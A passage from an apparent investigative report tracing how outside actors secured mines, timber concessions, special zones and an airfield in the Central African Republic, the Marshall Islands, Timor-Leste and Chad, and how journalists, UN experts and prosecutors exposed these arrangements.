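On 30 July 2018 gunmen killed three Russian journalists on a road north of Sibut, a town north-east of Bangui. Orkhan Dzhemal was a war reporter, Alexander Rastorguyev a documentary director and Kirill Radchenko a cameraman. They had come to film Wagner for a news outlet funded by Mikhail Khodorkovsky, an exiled businessman and opponent of the Kremlin. Their driver survived and said armed men speaking Arabic had stopped the car.

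Russian and Central African authorities treated the killings as a robbery. In January 2019 the Dossier Center, an investigative group that Khodorkovsky also funds, published an analysis of phone records. The group said a Central African gendarme had followed the journalists, had been in frequent contact with their driver and had also been in touch with a Russian instructor from Prigozhin's network. Russian officials continued to call the killings a robbery.

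Phone records can show that two people spoke and roughly where they were, but not what they said or who fired the shots. The Dossier Center's findings give good reason to doubt that this was a chance robbery, but they don't prove that Wagner ordered it. No one is known to have been convicted.

Readers around the world learned from news reports of the deaths that Wagner was in the country, and other reporters learned that a trip to the mines could get them killed. Some investigators still went. Dukhan and de Koning did fieldwork from 2022 to early 2025 but withheld their sources' names because of the risk of reprisals. Much of what outsiders know about Wagner's companies comes from records and images they could study from abroad.

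### The company on the gold mine

Lobaye Invest was the first of Wagner's mining companies to attract wide attention. In August 2019 CNN linked it to Prigozhin and reported that it was paying to train Central African soldiers as well as looking for diamonds and gold. The Sentry later found trade records in which Kraoma Mining, a company in Madagascar, ordered equipment from a Russian firm, M-Finance, on Lobaye Invest's behalf. Earlier investigations had linked all three companies to Wagner.

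The most valuable site was Ndassima, a gold deposit in the centre of the country that the mines ministry estimated to be worth $2.8 billion. A Canadian company, Axmin, held the permit but had suspended its project because rebels occupied the area. In 2020 the government transferred the permit to Midas Ressources, apparently without legal basis.

The Sentry found only partial evidence of who owned Midas. The company did not appear in the country's commercial register. A notarised document from November 2019 pointed to a parent company in Madagascar, whose sole shareholder had once worked for Kraoma Mining. The telephone number on Midas's website belonged to William Wabem Ndede, a diamond trader related to Touadéra. The shareholder, Ndede and Midas did not reply to The Sentry.

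The government's own officials knew little more about Midas. In December 2020 the mines minister told Touadéra in an internal note that the company was Russian. In an attached memorandum, officials admitted they did not know what was in its statutory file, although the state had granted the company a 25-year permit.

The Sentry also published a document from March 2020 in which Commercial Bank Centrafrique guaranteed a $500,000 loan to Midas. The Gabonese group BGFIBank controls the bank, and BGFIBank's Congolese branch moved money for President Kabila's circle.

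Equipment at the mine linked it to Wagner more strongly than the weak evidence of a shareholder's old job and a phone number. UN experts saw a Chekan there, a landmine-resistant vehicle made exclusively for Wagner. Dukhan and de Koning think it was probably one of five that Russia had declared to the UN and delivered overland from Sudan in March 2021. If so, Russia's own declaration helped connect a vehicle supplied to the state with a private gold mine.

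Satellite images helped establish a timeline. Pictures by the company Maxar from May and July 2022 show an industrial plant, a queue of trucks and a military helicopter of the type Wagner used. Google Earth images from April 2023, examined by Dukhan and de Koning, show two helicopters inside the perimeter. Maxar's pictures also show that a village of artisanal miners near Ndassima disappeared between November 2020 and May 2022. The images alone could not establish that people in the area had been attacked, but villagers and militiamen told The Sentry that Wagner fighters, soldiers and allied militias had attacked them.

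### Five tonnes of gold, on paper

Mining experts consulted by Dukhan and de Koning used satellite images to estimate that Ndassima could produce more than five tonnes of gold a year, worth about $250 million at export prices. The mine may have produced less than this capacity, but it may also have earned more per tonne, because the government undervalued gold exports by almost half in 2025. Midas has never declared any production, sales or exports. A source in the mines ministry said that Midas's only payments to the government were about $42,700 in surface taxes in 2024. The 3% royalty alone would be $7.5 million on $250 million of exports.

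Nobody has publicly traced most of this gold out of the country. The Sentry identified 15 Wagner-operated aircraft that had flown between the Central African Republic and Sudan, where the group owned another gold company. The research group All Eyes on Wagner followed an engineer's journey from Libya to Bangui and on to Ndassima, and his itinerary matched the flights of a Wagner-operated Ilyushin cargo plane. No public cargo manifests show whether the plane left with gold.

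A smaller amount apparently went through a licensed exporter, Sigma Gold. Trade insiders told Dukhan and de Koning that a man associated with the company had been buying gold from Wagner since 2022. Sigma Gold's export records for two months, covering 90 kilograms, list Bambari, the district around Ndassima, among the gold's places of origin. The company did not reply to their questions.

From mid-2021 the state also let Wagner use three large planes, which had become the property of the Central African defence ministry without notice to the UN. They carried men and equipment between Russia, Syria, Libya, Sudan and Bangui under Central African registration. This was therefore partly a hosting arrangement, because the country provided a base and aircraft registration for operations elsewhere.

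The Sochi talks covered protection and mining together, and the permits show what some of the companies received, but no published contract sets out how many guards the state gets in exchange for a mine. The mines ministry, which handled the permits, apparently did not know the price either. In a memo to Touadéra that The Sentry saw, it argued that the state had a right to know what Russia was investing in national security, so that it could work out the compensation.

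### Bois Rouge and its customs papers

Wagner's timber business left a much fuller record, which allAfrica's *Wood for War* (2026) reconstructs from the work of several investigators. On 9 February 2021, while government troops and Wagner were driving rebels back from Bangui, the state gave Bois Rouge, a company that had never cut down a tree, a forest concession larger than Greater London. It also gave the company a moratorium on rent and export tax, which researchers consider unlawful.

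Bois Rouge was registered in Bangui in March 2019 as a local firm headed by a Central African. But All Eyes on Wagner found that the organisers of a forestry forum in Shanghai that October had listed it under Russia, with two Russian representatives. One of them, Artem Tolmachov, was also on the payroll of two other companies tied to Prigozhin.

The US Treasury later said outright that the Central African government had granted the concession in return for Wagner's services. This is the clearest public account of any of Wagner's deals in the country, but it comes from a sanctions announcement, and such announcements give a government's conclusions without all of the evidence.

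The logs were easier to trace than gold because they had to go by truck through Cameroon to the port of Douala. In 2023 CBS News filmed the convoys and obtained about 100 export documents. Dukhan and de Koning used Cameroonian customs records to count 839 cubic metres exported in 2022 and 5,810 in 2023. Earthsight, a British environmental group, found that a Danish company had taken 465 cubic metres in 2022, which would be more than half of that year's total if both counts cover the same shipments.

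The customs values are a poor guide to what the wood was worth. The 2022 exports were declared at $156,468, or less than $200 a cubic metre. Earthsight put the retail value of the Danish shipments alone at €3.4 million, about forty times as much per cubic metre. Even so, Dukhan and de Koning estimate that Wagner's total profit from timber was only $1 million to $5 million.

### The guards, the companies and the abuses

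Outsiders learned about Wagner's presence, its businesses and its violence at different times, so each needs its own dates.

| Date | Presence | Businesses | Abuses in the 2021 offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2018: the first instructors arrive | 2018, at Lobaye Invest | Early 2021 |
| First public report of substance | By 31 July 2018: news of the journalists' deaths | August 2019 at the latest: CNN on Lobaye Invest | March 2021: a warning from a group of UN experts |
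| Documentary proof | After September 2021: staffing figures obtained by *Le Monde* | 2022 for Bois Rouge; June 2023 for much of the evidence on Midas | June 2021, in part: documents and testimony obtained by The Sentry and CNN |
| Official finding | June 2021: the UN panel, on the instructors' part in combat | July 2023: a British parliamentary inquiry | June 2021: the UN panel |

CNN's report exposed the whole exchange at most 22 months after it began, counting from the Sochi talks. Exposure came far sooner than in Guinea or Congo, mainly because guards have to work in public view. The documents on Midas took almost four years longer to become public.

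The abuses were exposed fastest because survivors could describe them. In March 2021 UN experts warned of mass summary executions, torture and forced disappearances by the army and Wagner. Three months later, The Sentry and CNN published accounts of killings and torture. But evidence that a fighter killed someone at a mine does not show who owns the mine. No international court has ruled on these crimes. In October 2025, Truth Hounds' *Communication under Article 15 of the Statute of the International Criminal Court* (2025) asked the court's prosecutor to examine crimes committed in the country since 2018.

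### Prigozhin's son and the Africa Corps

Prigozhin died in a plane crash in August 2023, two months after leading a mutiny in Russia. Russia's defence ministry set up the Africa Corps, which has taken over from Wagner in Mali and is replacing it elsewhere. In the Central African Republic, Wagner's business seems to have passed to Prigozhin's son Pavel, now 28.

In October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Pavel Prigozhin commands about 500 mercenaries in the Central African Republic and has expanded production at Ndassima. The Hebrew translation in the Israeli newspaper Globes, *הפלייבוי שירש את צבא שכירי החרב הידוע לשמצה בעולם*, cites his father's will, published by All Eyes on Wagner, which names him as the main heir. It also cites the Geneva researchers' estimate that the family's legal and illegal businesses bring in more than $400 million a year. Wagner and Central African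 officials did not respond to the newspaper. The will is evidence of inheritance, but it does not show whose name is now on Midas's papers. Much of the account of his control comes from officials, researchers and former associates.

In August 2025 Moscow asked Touadéra to replace Wagner with the Africa Corps and to pay in cash, according to an Associated Press report cited in HotNews.ro's *În interiorul ultimului bastion Wagner din Africa*. His government preferred to keep Wagner and pay in minerals. Africa Intelligence's *Wagner and Africa Corps figure out how to work together* reported in September 2026 that the two forces had divided the work after months of talks. Wagner keeps its security and business contracts, and the Africa Corps is reducing its presence in Bangui.

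The government now says a little more than it used to. Pascal Bida Koyagbele, a minister close to Touadéra, told Agence France-Presse that the Africa Corps was in the country "with the others" and that Wagner's men generally guided the newcomers. The communications minister, Evariste Ngamana, said it did not matter which group it was and told the reporters to ask the Russians. Their remarks appear in Hindustan Times' *In C.Africa, Russia's Wagner Group muscles in on daily life*, which also describes Wagner's newer trade in beer, water and vodka.

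### Why publicity did not end it

Touadéra did not need the arrangement to be secret. Rebels tried to take Bangui in late 2020 and early 2021, and he later said that a coup would have been guaranteed if they had entered the city. He was unlikely to send away the Wagner guards protecting him over revelations about who owned a gold mine.

Publicity cost Touadéra money. France and the European Union suspended their budget support in 2021 in response to his partnership with Russia. A similar suspension helped to force Mozambique to admit its hidden loans and accept an audit, but Touadéra turned to less regulated funding, including cryptocurrency schemes, and declared in 2022 that "the formal economy is no longer an option". In 2023 the IMF agreed to lend in return for more transparency, but Dukhan and de Koning say that the government has carried out few of the reforms.

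Meanwhile, domestic oversight of mining weakened. Constitutional changes in 2023 removed parliament's right to approve mining permits. Dukhan and de Koning report that in 2024 Dmitry Sytii, Wagner's chief representative in the country, threatened a mining officer with death for trying to investigate Ndassima, and that another official lost his job after visiting the site.

Sanctions worked better on timber than on gold. When All Eyes on Wagner began publishing its findings in 2022, Bois Rouge changed its name to Wood International Group. The United States sanctioned the renamed company in September 2023, and Cameroon's shipping agents warned their members to be careful. The company sent its last shipment within a month. Two apparent front companies exported another 550 cubic metres in 2024, but the sawmill looked abandoned by September of that year. The business was already making little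 money, which may have hastened its end.

Gold is worth far more for its weight and can leave on a private plane. Financial-sector sources said that Midas and the diamond company Diamville also kept accounts at major banks in the country until each was individually sanctioned, even though Wagner had been on sanctions lists since 2017.

Once sanctions covered the gold companies, the government helped to disguise who owned their gold. In April 2026 Pavel Prigozhin met officials at his hotel in Bangui to discuss how to keep shipping the gold, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Sada El-Balad's *وريث «فاجنر» يفرض قبضته على ذهب أفريقيا الوسطى*. The mines minister agreed to issue documents stating that the gold belonged to the state. Officials and local researchers said that by October, shipments had been going to Belarus for three months.

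## Marshall Islands and Timor-Leste: special zones for outside investors

A special zone is a territory inside a state with its own rules on tax, companies, immigration or policing. Because those rules replace national ones, somebody usually has to write them into a bill or decree that other politicians can read. This makes a zone harder to give away secretly than a gold mine, which officials in the Central African Republic could transfer with a permit that hardly anyone saw.

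Two Chinese-born promoters sought a special zone for outside investors on Rongelap, an atoll in the Marshall Islands, and bribed legislators to support it. They never got the zone, and they have admitted conspiring to bribe officials. In Oecusse, a region of Timor-Leste, the authorities opened a zone, and within nine months police had raided a suspected scam centre in the region. No court is known to have found that anybody paid an official in the Oecusse case.

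### A city on a contaminated atoll

In 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated Rongelap, and most of its people now live elsewhere in the Marshall Islands. Cary Yan and Gina Zhou offered to clean up the atoll and build a city there. OCCRP's *Chinese ‘Miracle Water’ Grifters Infiltrated the UN and Bribed Politicians* (2023) describes plans for artificial islands with resorts, a gaming district and foreign embassies. The Rongelap Atoll Special Administrative Region would have had its own courts and immigration laws, and investors would have paid little or no tax.

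Yan had sold "miracle water" at $150 a bottle. A Chinese court later found that he and his brother had defrauded nearly 20,000 people of more than $18 million. To look respectable, he bought access to the United Nations. Francis Lorenzo, a Dominican diplomat, persuaded the founder of a small New York charity to hand it over to Yan, who renamed it the World Organization of Governance and Competitiveness. The charity was accredited with the UN's Economic and Social Council and could organise events at UN headquarters. American prosecutors said Yan paid Lorenzo $1 million to arrange the takeover.

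Kenneth Kedi, the speaker of the Marshallese parliament and the member for Rongelap, told OCCRP that the UN connection was enough to make him welcome the couple. But the charity's New York office also gave American prosecutors a way to charge the couple over bribes paid in the Pacific.

### A "loan", a refusal and an envelope's worth of cash

The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney Announces Extradition Of Two Defendants Charged With Bribing High-Level Officials* summarizes the indictment, which alleges that the couple were talking to Marshallese officials about Rongelap by December 2016. In April 2018 they allegedly launched the plan at a conference in Hong Kong, with the charity paying for the officials' travel, rooms and entertainment. Before mid-August they allegedly began offering legislators cash and other incentives to support a bill creating the zone, and they continued until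 at least 1 November.

The indictment identifies six officials by number instead of name. *RASAR promoters charged in alleged bribery scheme* (Johnson, 2022), in the weekly Marshall Islands Journal, lists the allegations about each, including that Official-4 received $22,000, which Zhou called a "loan", that Official-3 received cash, and that Official-5 refused a bribe. According to IFC Review's *Marshall Islands ex-president demands inquiry into mini-state plot*, another official accepted Yan's investment in a private business and appointed him a special adviser to the atoll.

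The known bribes totaled tens of thousands of dollars, less than a tenth of what prosecutors said Yan paid for the charity and far below the millions paid in Guinea. But the Marshallese parliament has 33 members, so a promoter needs only 17 votes for a majority, and some members may support the project anyway. Kedi said he backed the zone because he thought the United States had done too little to repair the damage from its tests.

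The American and Marshallese accounts differ on whether the bill was ever introduced. Prosecutors say that legislators officially introduced it in mid-August 2018. Johnson says they never did, because a bill of this kind needed a cabinet member's support and President Hilda Heine's government refused to give it. RNZ's *Remote Marshall Islands atoll plans to become the 'next Hong Kong'* (2018) supports Johnson's account. Published on 21 September, five weeks after the supposed introduction, it described the legislation as a draft that had yet to go before parliament. The disagreement does not affect the bribery charge, since paying someone to support a bill is a crime whether or not the bill advances.

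### What people in Majuro knew in 2018

Much about the zone was already public when RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, published that story. The Marianas Business Journal had seen the draft law and reported its tax breaks, tax-free port and services for offshore companies. The draft also exempted the region from two financial provisions of national law, which raised fears of money laundering. Rongelap's mayor, James Matayoshi, and a lawyer on the project, John Masek, confirmed the proposed laws but denied that they would enable financial crime.

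The story also named the main backers as Yan, Kedi, Matayoshi and Kessai Note, a former president. It reported that the American embassy had raised concerns with the government, but it did not mention bribes. Advertisements on Chinese websites claimed that buyers had already taken as many as 1,000 houses on the atoll, although Matayoshi and Masek said nothing would be for sale until parliament had passed the law. The environment minister, David Paul, said people had asked him for passports because of the bill. "This needs to be exposed," he told the Marianas Business Journal.

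The attorney general's office declared the draft unconstitutional, and the government rejected it. In November 2018, eight senators brought a motion of no confidence against Heine. Their stated grounds included her plan to make a cryptocurrency legal tender, a theft from the national trust fund and her treatment of the outer islands. Heine called these a "smokescreen" and told RNZ, in *'It is baseless'* (2018), that the real issue was Rongelap. Kedi denied any connection. The motion failed on 12 November with a 16–16 vote, one short of the 17 it needed. RNZ's *Marshall Islands president narrowly survives no confidence vote* (2018) reports that one member was absent for medical treatment.

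The motion's supporters had grounds other than Rongelap, since the International Monetary Fund had also warned against the cryptocurrency. But the indictment later gave Heine's explanation some support. According to Johnson, an official who had worked with Yan and Zhou on the bill emailed them on 1 December to promise "revenge" against the president who had blocked it. The email shows that at least one official resented her for the zone's defeat, but not that anyone sold a vote in the no-confidence motion. The charges, as the Justice Department summarised them, concern the bill and a later resolution.

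Heine had suspicions but little evidence. She told RNZ in 2018 that she had no evidence of Chinese state involvement. Her government searched for records of when and how the couple had obtained their Marshallese passports, but she told OCCRP that it never found out. If the indictment is right, Official-5 knew more, having turned down a cash bribe that autumn. Johnson thinks Official-5 was probably a cabinet minister, since the promoters needed one to introduce the bill. Whether or not Official-5 told colleagues, the allegation did not become public for almost four years.

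### A vote shortly before eleven at night

Heine lost the presidency in January 2020, after elections the previous November, and the couple tried again. On 7 March, prosecutors say, they gave a close relative of a legislator $7,000 in cash to spend on winning other legislators' support. They promised more and said they had previously carried larger sums into the country through the United States. The level of detail suggests that someone present recorded the meeting or talked to investigators.

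This time the promoters wanted a resolution that would approve the idea and leave the detailed law for later. Parliament adopted it on 20 March, the last night of the session. Marshall Islands Journal's *Nitijela backs RASAR plan* (2020) reports that the vote took place shortly before 11 pm, with 18 members present and most of the opposition gone. Two members objected, and the rest approved it by voice vote, which does not record how each member voted. The resolution required the cabinet to prepare whatever laws the zone needed.

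Political rivals had been able to stop the zone in 2018 because they controlled the cabinet, but in 2020 they could only complain. Heine wrote on Twitter that the plan meant money for a few people and a foothold for China. The newspaper could report who was in the chamber and what they approved, but it did not report the $7,000.

By then the FBI had been investigating the couple for almost a year. Monica Westin, the charity's founder, told OCCRP that agents approached her in April 2019 and that she gave them evidence of how Lorenzo had helped Yan and Zhou take over her organisation. Investigators could use the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the American law against bribing foreign officials, because they found evidence that the couple had used the New York charity for the bribery. If Yan had worked only through a company in Hong Kong, American prosecutors would have had a weaker claim to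 jurisdiction.

Prosecutors filed the charges in August 2020, but the court kept them sealed. Thai police arrested the couple that November at the request of the United States, and the arrests ended the Rongelap plan. The charges became public on 2 September 2022, when Thailand extradited the couple. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Head of Non-Governmental Organization Sentenced for Bribing Officials* says each pleaded guilty that December to one count of conspiring to break the anti-bribery law. In 2023 Zhou received a sentence of two years and seven months, and Yan received three years and six months.

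### Bribery proved, but not against each official

The guilty pleas establish that Yan and Zhou conspired to bribe Marshallese officials, but not that every payment alleged in the indictment was made, because the other counts never went to trial. The pleas are also not convictions of the officials.

When Heine asked parliament in September 2022 what the government would do about those who had taken bribes, Kedi held a Bible and said he had never taken one. In December 2023 the US State Department barred Kessai Note and another member of parliament, Mike Halferty, from entering the United States, saying that both had accepted bribes in cash and services for supporting the bill. Note told the Marshall Islands Journal that "the whole thing is predicated on false accusations", according to RNZ's *US sanctions Marshall Islands elected leaders for corruption* (2023). The entry ban requires "credible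 information" of significant corruption, a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires.

Both men had easily won re-election the month before. Voters knew by then that the promoters had admitted bribery, but the American government had not yet named either man. The Marshallese foreign minister said the cabinet had referred the matter to the attorney general.

In December 2024 the State Department also barred Kevin Kedi, a Rongelap councilman, for accepting a cash bribe to support the bill. He is not the speaker, Kenneth Kedi. The department's statement appears in Illyria's *An Albanian politician and a judge from North Macedonia designated*.

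The United States deported Yan and Zhou to the Marshall Islands after their sentences. OCCRP's *Convicted Fraudsters Stranded Abroad After Marshall Islands Revokes Their Passports* reports that the Marshall Islands later cancelled their passports, whose origin Heine's government had been unable to trace.

### A raid in Oecusse

Oecusse belongs to Timor-Leste but lies on the Indonesian half of the island of Timor, cut off from the rest of the country. In December 2024 its regional government opened a free trade zone called the Oecusse Digital Centre. In late August 2025 police raided a suspected scam centre in the region and detained more than 30 people from Indonesia, Malaysia and China.

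Scam centres are workplaces where staff defraud strangers online or by phone, often by pretending to be a romantic partner or an investment adviser. Many of the workers were lured by false job offers and then held by force. Khaosod English's *UN Report Says Scam Centers Are Spreading in East Timor* (2025) reports that police detained the foreigners in Oecusse for working without permission, and that it was unclear whether they had been trafficked. On the day of a raid, police can establish an immigration offence much more easily than fraud, because they need only check the workers' papers, whereas a fraud case needs victims and evidence from phones and computers.

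On 11 September, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) published an alert linking the new zone in Oecusse to a suspected scam call operation and a suspicious network of companies (*UN reports scam centers in Timor-Leste*, 2025). The Tribune's *East Timor emerges as new hotspot for scam centre operations, UN warns*, relaying Al Jazeera's coverage, says that criminal networks had entered the region through foreign investment schemes. On this account, the companies gave the criminals a lawful reason to be there. Police can use links between companies to find the people behind a site, but a link to a suspect firm does not prove that another company committed a crime.

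According to Insurance Business' *Asian crime syndicates establish scam hubs near Australian border*, UNODC also said that events in Timor-Leste bore "stark similarities" to the beginnings of the scam-centre crisis in the Mekong countries and the Philippines. UNODC had watched criminals move into several zones, so it knew to examine the next one early. Heine's government had no such experience with Yan, and OCCRP did not describe his history of fraud in China until 2023.

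### Allegations from inside the government

In early September 2025, shortly before the alert, one of Timor-Leste's most senior political officials wrote on Facebook about criminals trying to get a foothold in the country. The Conversation's *Asia’s scamming gangs target Timor-Leste as their next frontier* (2025), which introduces an interview with the anthropologist Michael Rose, calls the allegations "explosive" and describes a domestic movement to keep the gangs out. The timing was awkward for the government because Timor-Leste was due to join the Association of Southeast Asian Nations in October.

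On 18 September João Belo dos Reis, an interior ministry spokesman, said that police were working with local and foreign partners to identify companies linked to online gambling and fraud (Lusa, *Timor-Leste*, 2025). His statement committed the police to looking beyond the site they had already raided, but he did not say which companies they suspected or who had let those companies in.

None of this proves a capture arrangement. The regional government opened the zone publicly, and governments have honest reasons to want foreign investment in a remote district. The raid showed that foreigners were working there illegally. The alert linked the site and a group of companies to the zone, and a senior politician alleged that criminals wanted a base. To build a bribery case, investigators would need evidence that an official took something in return for a licence, a permit or protection.

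UNODC's next assessment was cautious about how far the criminals had got. *UNODC warns Timor-Leste vulnerable to expansion of global cybercrime networks* (2026), published in July by the national news agency Tatoli, says the country "could emerge" as a new base for online fraud and that Oecusse and its Digital Centre are "particularly vulnerable". It describes criminals who move to countries with weak oversight and pose as foreign investors, a practice UNODC calls "jurisdiction shopping". Tatoli's summary blames weak institutions and unfinished laws, and does not accuse any Timorese official of taking a bribe.

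The same article includes a police photograph of raids on suspected scam compounds in Bebonuk, in the capital, Dili, where officers arrested 110 foreigners. That is more than three times the minimum number detained in Oecusse, and Dili is outside that region. Scam operators can apparently work from ordinary city buildings, though a special zone may be convenient for them.

### Public plans and private payments

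| Date | Rongelap bribes | Suspected scam centre in Oecusse |
|---|---|---|
| Start | By mid-August 2018 | Unknown; the zone opened in December 2024 |
| First public report of substance | 2 September 2022: the unsealed indictment | 11 September 2025: UNODC's alert, on the criminal links only |
| Documentary proof | None identified for the payments themselves | None identified of a deal with officials |
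| Official finding | December 2022: guilty pleas in New York | None identified of a deal with officials |

The Rongelap bribes stayed hidden for about four years, or nearly four and a half if counted from the free trips to Hong Kong. The plan became widely known much sooner, at its launch in April 2018, about 16 months after the first recorded talks. In Oecusse, the alert came nine months after the zone opened. The scam centre may have started later than the zone, in which case it was found even faster, or it may have been operating before the zone existed.

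Both zones attracted attention early because their promoters could not work entirely in private. Yan needed a law, so he had to show a draft to politicians who might oppose it. He also needed investors, which is why he hired a convention centre in Hong Kong and why advertisements for houses appeared online before the houses had any legal basis. Someone who wanted a protected site only for themselves would have no reason to advertise it.

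Local opponents could obstruct the deal without discovering the bribes. Heine's government rejected the Rongelap bill because of its provisions on courts, tax and financial rules. This is an advantage of making rulers legislate, since critics can object to a bad law without proving why anyone supports it. But politicians who backed the zone could also cite honest reasons, including jobs and the return of displaced islanders, so reporters could not tell from their support alone who had been paid.

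Much of the evidence of payment that led to the guilty pleas came through an investigation in New York, where a charity founder was willing to talk about how she had lost control of her organisation. Years of publicity in Majuro had not produced that evidence, and reporters could have followed every debate about Rongelap without learning of the $22,000 "loan". The local dispute may have helped draw attention to the couple, but OCCRP's account of the FBI case starts with the charity.

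Oecusse also shows that a public law offers less protection once a zone exists. The authorities must announce a zone when they create it, but a later tenant may need only a company registration and a lease, which are unlikely to prompt a parliamentary debate. An outside actor who wants to avoid attention would therefore do better to move into an existing zone than to ask for a new one.

The workers were harder to hide, because a scam centre needs people at phones and keyboards, and a large group of foreigners in a quiet district is easy to notice. A computing site could run with far fewer staff, although it would leave other traces, such as heavy electricity use. Police must also be willing to act on what they see. The raid in Oecusse suggests that the people running the site had no reliable protection from the police, so its short life is weak evidence of how long a protected site would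 last.

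## Chad: satellite images of an airfield accused of supplying Sudan's war

The airfield at Amdjarass, a remote town in north-eastern Chad, allegedly had the host government's protection, unlike the suspected scam centre that police raided in Oecusse. UN experts, journalists and independent researchers say that the United Arab Emirates (UAE) flew weapons to the airfield from mid-2023. Trucks allegedly took the weapons on to the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group fighting the army in neighbouring Sudan. If Chad's rulers allowed this in return for some benefit to themselves, it was a hosting arrangement. The UAE denies sending arms and says its planes brought aid, partly for a field hospital it set up in Amdjarass.

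The RSF and Sudan's army went to war on 15 April 2023. A UN arms embargo has covered Darfur, the part of Sudan that borders Chad, since 2004, so anyone supplying weapons there had a reason to hide it.

### An airlift with no known destination

Aircraft broadcast their positions by radio, and websites collect the signals from receivers on the ground. A flight tracker known as Gerjon used these records in *Strange flights from UAE via Uganda* (2023) to count 28 flights by Ilyushin Il-76s, which are large cargo jets, from the UAE to Entebbe in Uganda between 16 May and 30 June 2023. Gerjon traced some of the planes back to the military side of Abu Dhabi's airport, which made commercial cargo unlikely.

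Half of the eight planes broadcast their full position. The others sent a more limited signal, so trackers could locate them only where several receivers picked it up at once. After Entebbe, most of the flights continued north-west. Gerjon tracked a few into the Central African Republic, where their signals disappeared while they were still at cruising altitude. Hours later the planes reappeared, heading the other way. The crews may have switched off their transmitters or flown out of range of the receivers.

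Flight tracking did not reveal where the planes had landed. After the first post, someone gave Gerjon evidence, still confidential, that pointed to Amdjarass. Gerjon then checked the company Planet's almost daily satellite pictures of the area. They showed no Il-76s at the airfield between 1 May and 20 June, and at least six in the last ten days of June. *The UAE airlift to Amdjarass, Chad* (2023) named the town on 3 July, about twelve days after the first plane appeared in the pictures.

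Gerjon doubted that these flights carried aid. The Emirates Red Crescent had already been flying relief to Abéché, a city 330 km away with good roads and about 74,000 Sudanese refugees nearby. Amdjarass was so isolated that Google Maps could not find a driving route between it and Abéché. Gerjon suggested that the flights were linked to a visit that Chad's transitional president, Mahamat Déby, had made to Abu Dhabi on 14 June, when the two governments signed five agreements, including one on "military, security and counter-terrorism". The post did not mention weapons for the RSF.

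### Matching a gap to a photograph

The Sudan Conflict Observatory, a monitoring project funded by the US State Department, later refined this method. For the observatory, Lynch (2024), in *Foreign Facilitators of Weapons Fueling Sudan's Civil War*, looked for satellite pictures taken while a plane's signal was missing. One Il-76 made this trip in January 2024:

| Time (UTC) | What happened | Record |
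|---|---|---|
| 11 January, 20:53 | The plane leaves Al Dhafra air base in Abu Dhabi | Transponder |
| 12 January, 03:02 to 04:42 | It stops in Nairobi | Transponder |
| 06:47 | Its signal ends over north-eastern Congo | Transponder |
| 09:08 | An aircraft the size of an Il-76 is on the ground at Amdjarass | Satellite picture |
| 14:13 | The signal returns over north-eastern Congo | Transponder |
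| 23:16 | The plane lands at Al Dhafra, after another stop in Nairobi | Transponder |

The picture is too coarse to show a registration number, so Lynch identified the plane by accounting for every other Il-76 flying over East and Central Africa at the time. This method identified seven flights by four planes, but another 35 cargo flights remained unidentified. Any count from satellite pictures is a minimum, because a plane that lands and leaves between two satellite passes doesn't appear in them.

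Lynch also compared pictures of the airfield from May 2022 and June 2024 and found new hangars and protective earth banks. UN investigators had previously found that three of the four planes took part in an airlift to the Libyan general Khalifa Haftar that broke an arms embargo.

Lynch concluded that it was 95 to 99% likely that the UAE had supplied weapons through Amdjarass. That estimate seems fair for the flights but generous for the cargo, which no satellite photographed. The argument that the planes carried weapons relied on their history, the construction, and the lack of refugees in the area or of any Chadian military campaign that would explain the traffic. These all make weapons more likely, but an aid operation could also use hangars and a plane with a bad record.

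### Crates on the road to Darfur

Witnesses supplied much of the evidence about the cargo. *Final report of the Panel of Experts on the Sudan* (Bernal Moncada, Larsen and colleagues, 2024) cites several sources in eastern Chad and Darfur, including local leaders and members of armed groups, who said that men unloaded weapons from the planes and put them on trucks several times a week. Convoys of one to three trucks, each with an armed Land Cruiser, left by the airport's western gate and drove to the border, where the RSF took over the shipments and carried them to its base at Zuruk in North Darfur. Most of the weapons then went to Khartoum by smugglers' routes.

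The experts faced the same limits that had hampered the Liberia panels, and the fighting kept them out of Darfur. They called the allegations against the UAE "credible", a weaker word than "proven". They were more definite about the route, which they identified as the RSF's main supply line.

A member of the Chadian security forces gave a similar account in Reuters' *UAE flights flood airstrip, UN says supplies weapons to Sudan rebels* (2024). He said his unit had escorted crates from Amdjarass to the border and handed them to RSF fighters. This is some of the most direct evidence that the Chadian state was involved, because people smuggling without the government's knowledge would not normally have its forces as an escort. But he spoke anonymously, and his account does not show who gave the order or why.

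Reuters also obtained a video of khaki crates on the tarmac, some with the UAE flag on them. Three weapons experts thought the crates were unlikely to contain aid because they looked like metal and sat low, while aid usually travels in cardboard boxes stacked high on pallets. One of the experts, a UN weapons inspector, said the crates on one pallet were "highly probably ammunition or weapons". Reuters could not verify what was inside.

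The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 10 August 2023 that Ugandan authorities had found weapons on an Emirati aid plane in June, according to Ahram Online's *UAE categorically denies supplying arms to any warring side in Sudan* (2023). Xinhua's *UAE denies supplying arms, ammunition to Sudan's warring parties* (2023) adds that the flight's papers listed aid for refugees. The report covers one plane in Uganda, so even if it is right, it does not show what later flights unloaded in Chad.

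Investigators could also examine the RSF's weapons. Bernal Moncada and colleagues report that from August 2023 the RSF had armed drones, howitzers and anti-aircraft missiles in Darfur that it had not used there before. The experts identified one missile, probably an SA-7, in a video the RSF itself posted. The timing fits the airlift, but the RSF also had supply lines through Libya and South Sudan, and the experts thought it had looted some guns from the army. An investigator would need more evidence to link a weapon found in Sudan to Amdjarass, such as a serial number that matched a shipping record.

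### A hospital that explains the planes

The two sides largely agree that planes flew to Amdjarass. The UAE acknowledged 122 flights there in a letter to the UN experts, according to Sudan War Monitor's *Full Text*. SourceMaterial's *UAE 'used Russian mercenary group to arm Sudan rebels'* reports that Sudan's complaint to the UN in March 2024 listed only 43 over roughly nine months. By December 2024, Reuters had identified 170 flights towards Amdjarass by UAE-based planes and confirmed that at least 86 had taken off from the UAE. The UAE told Reuters that it had sent 159 relief flights carrying over 10,000 tonnes of food and medical supplies.

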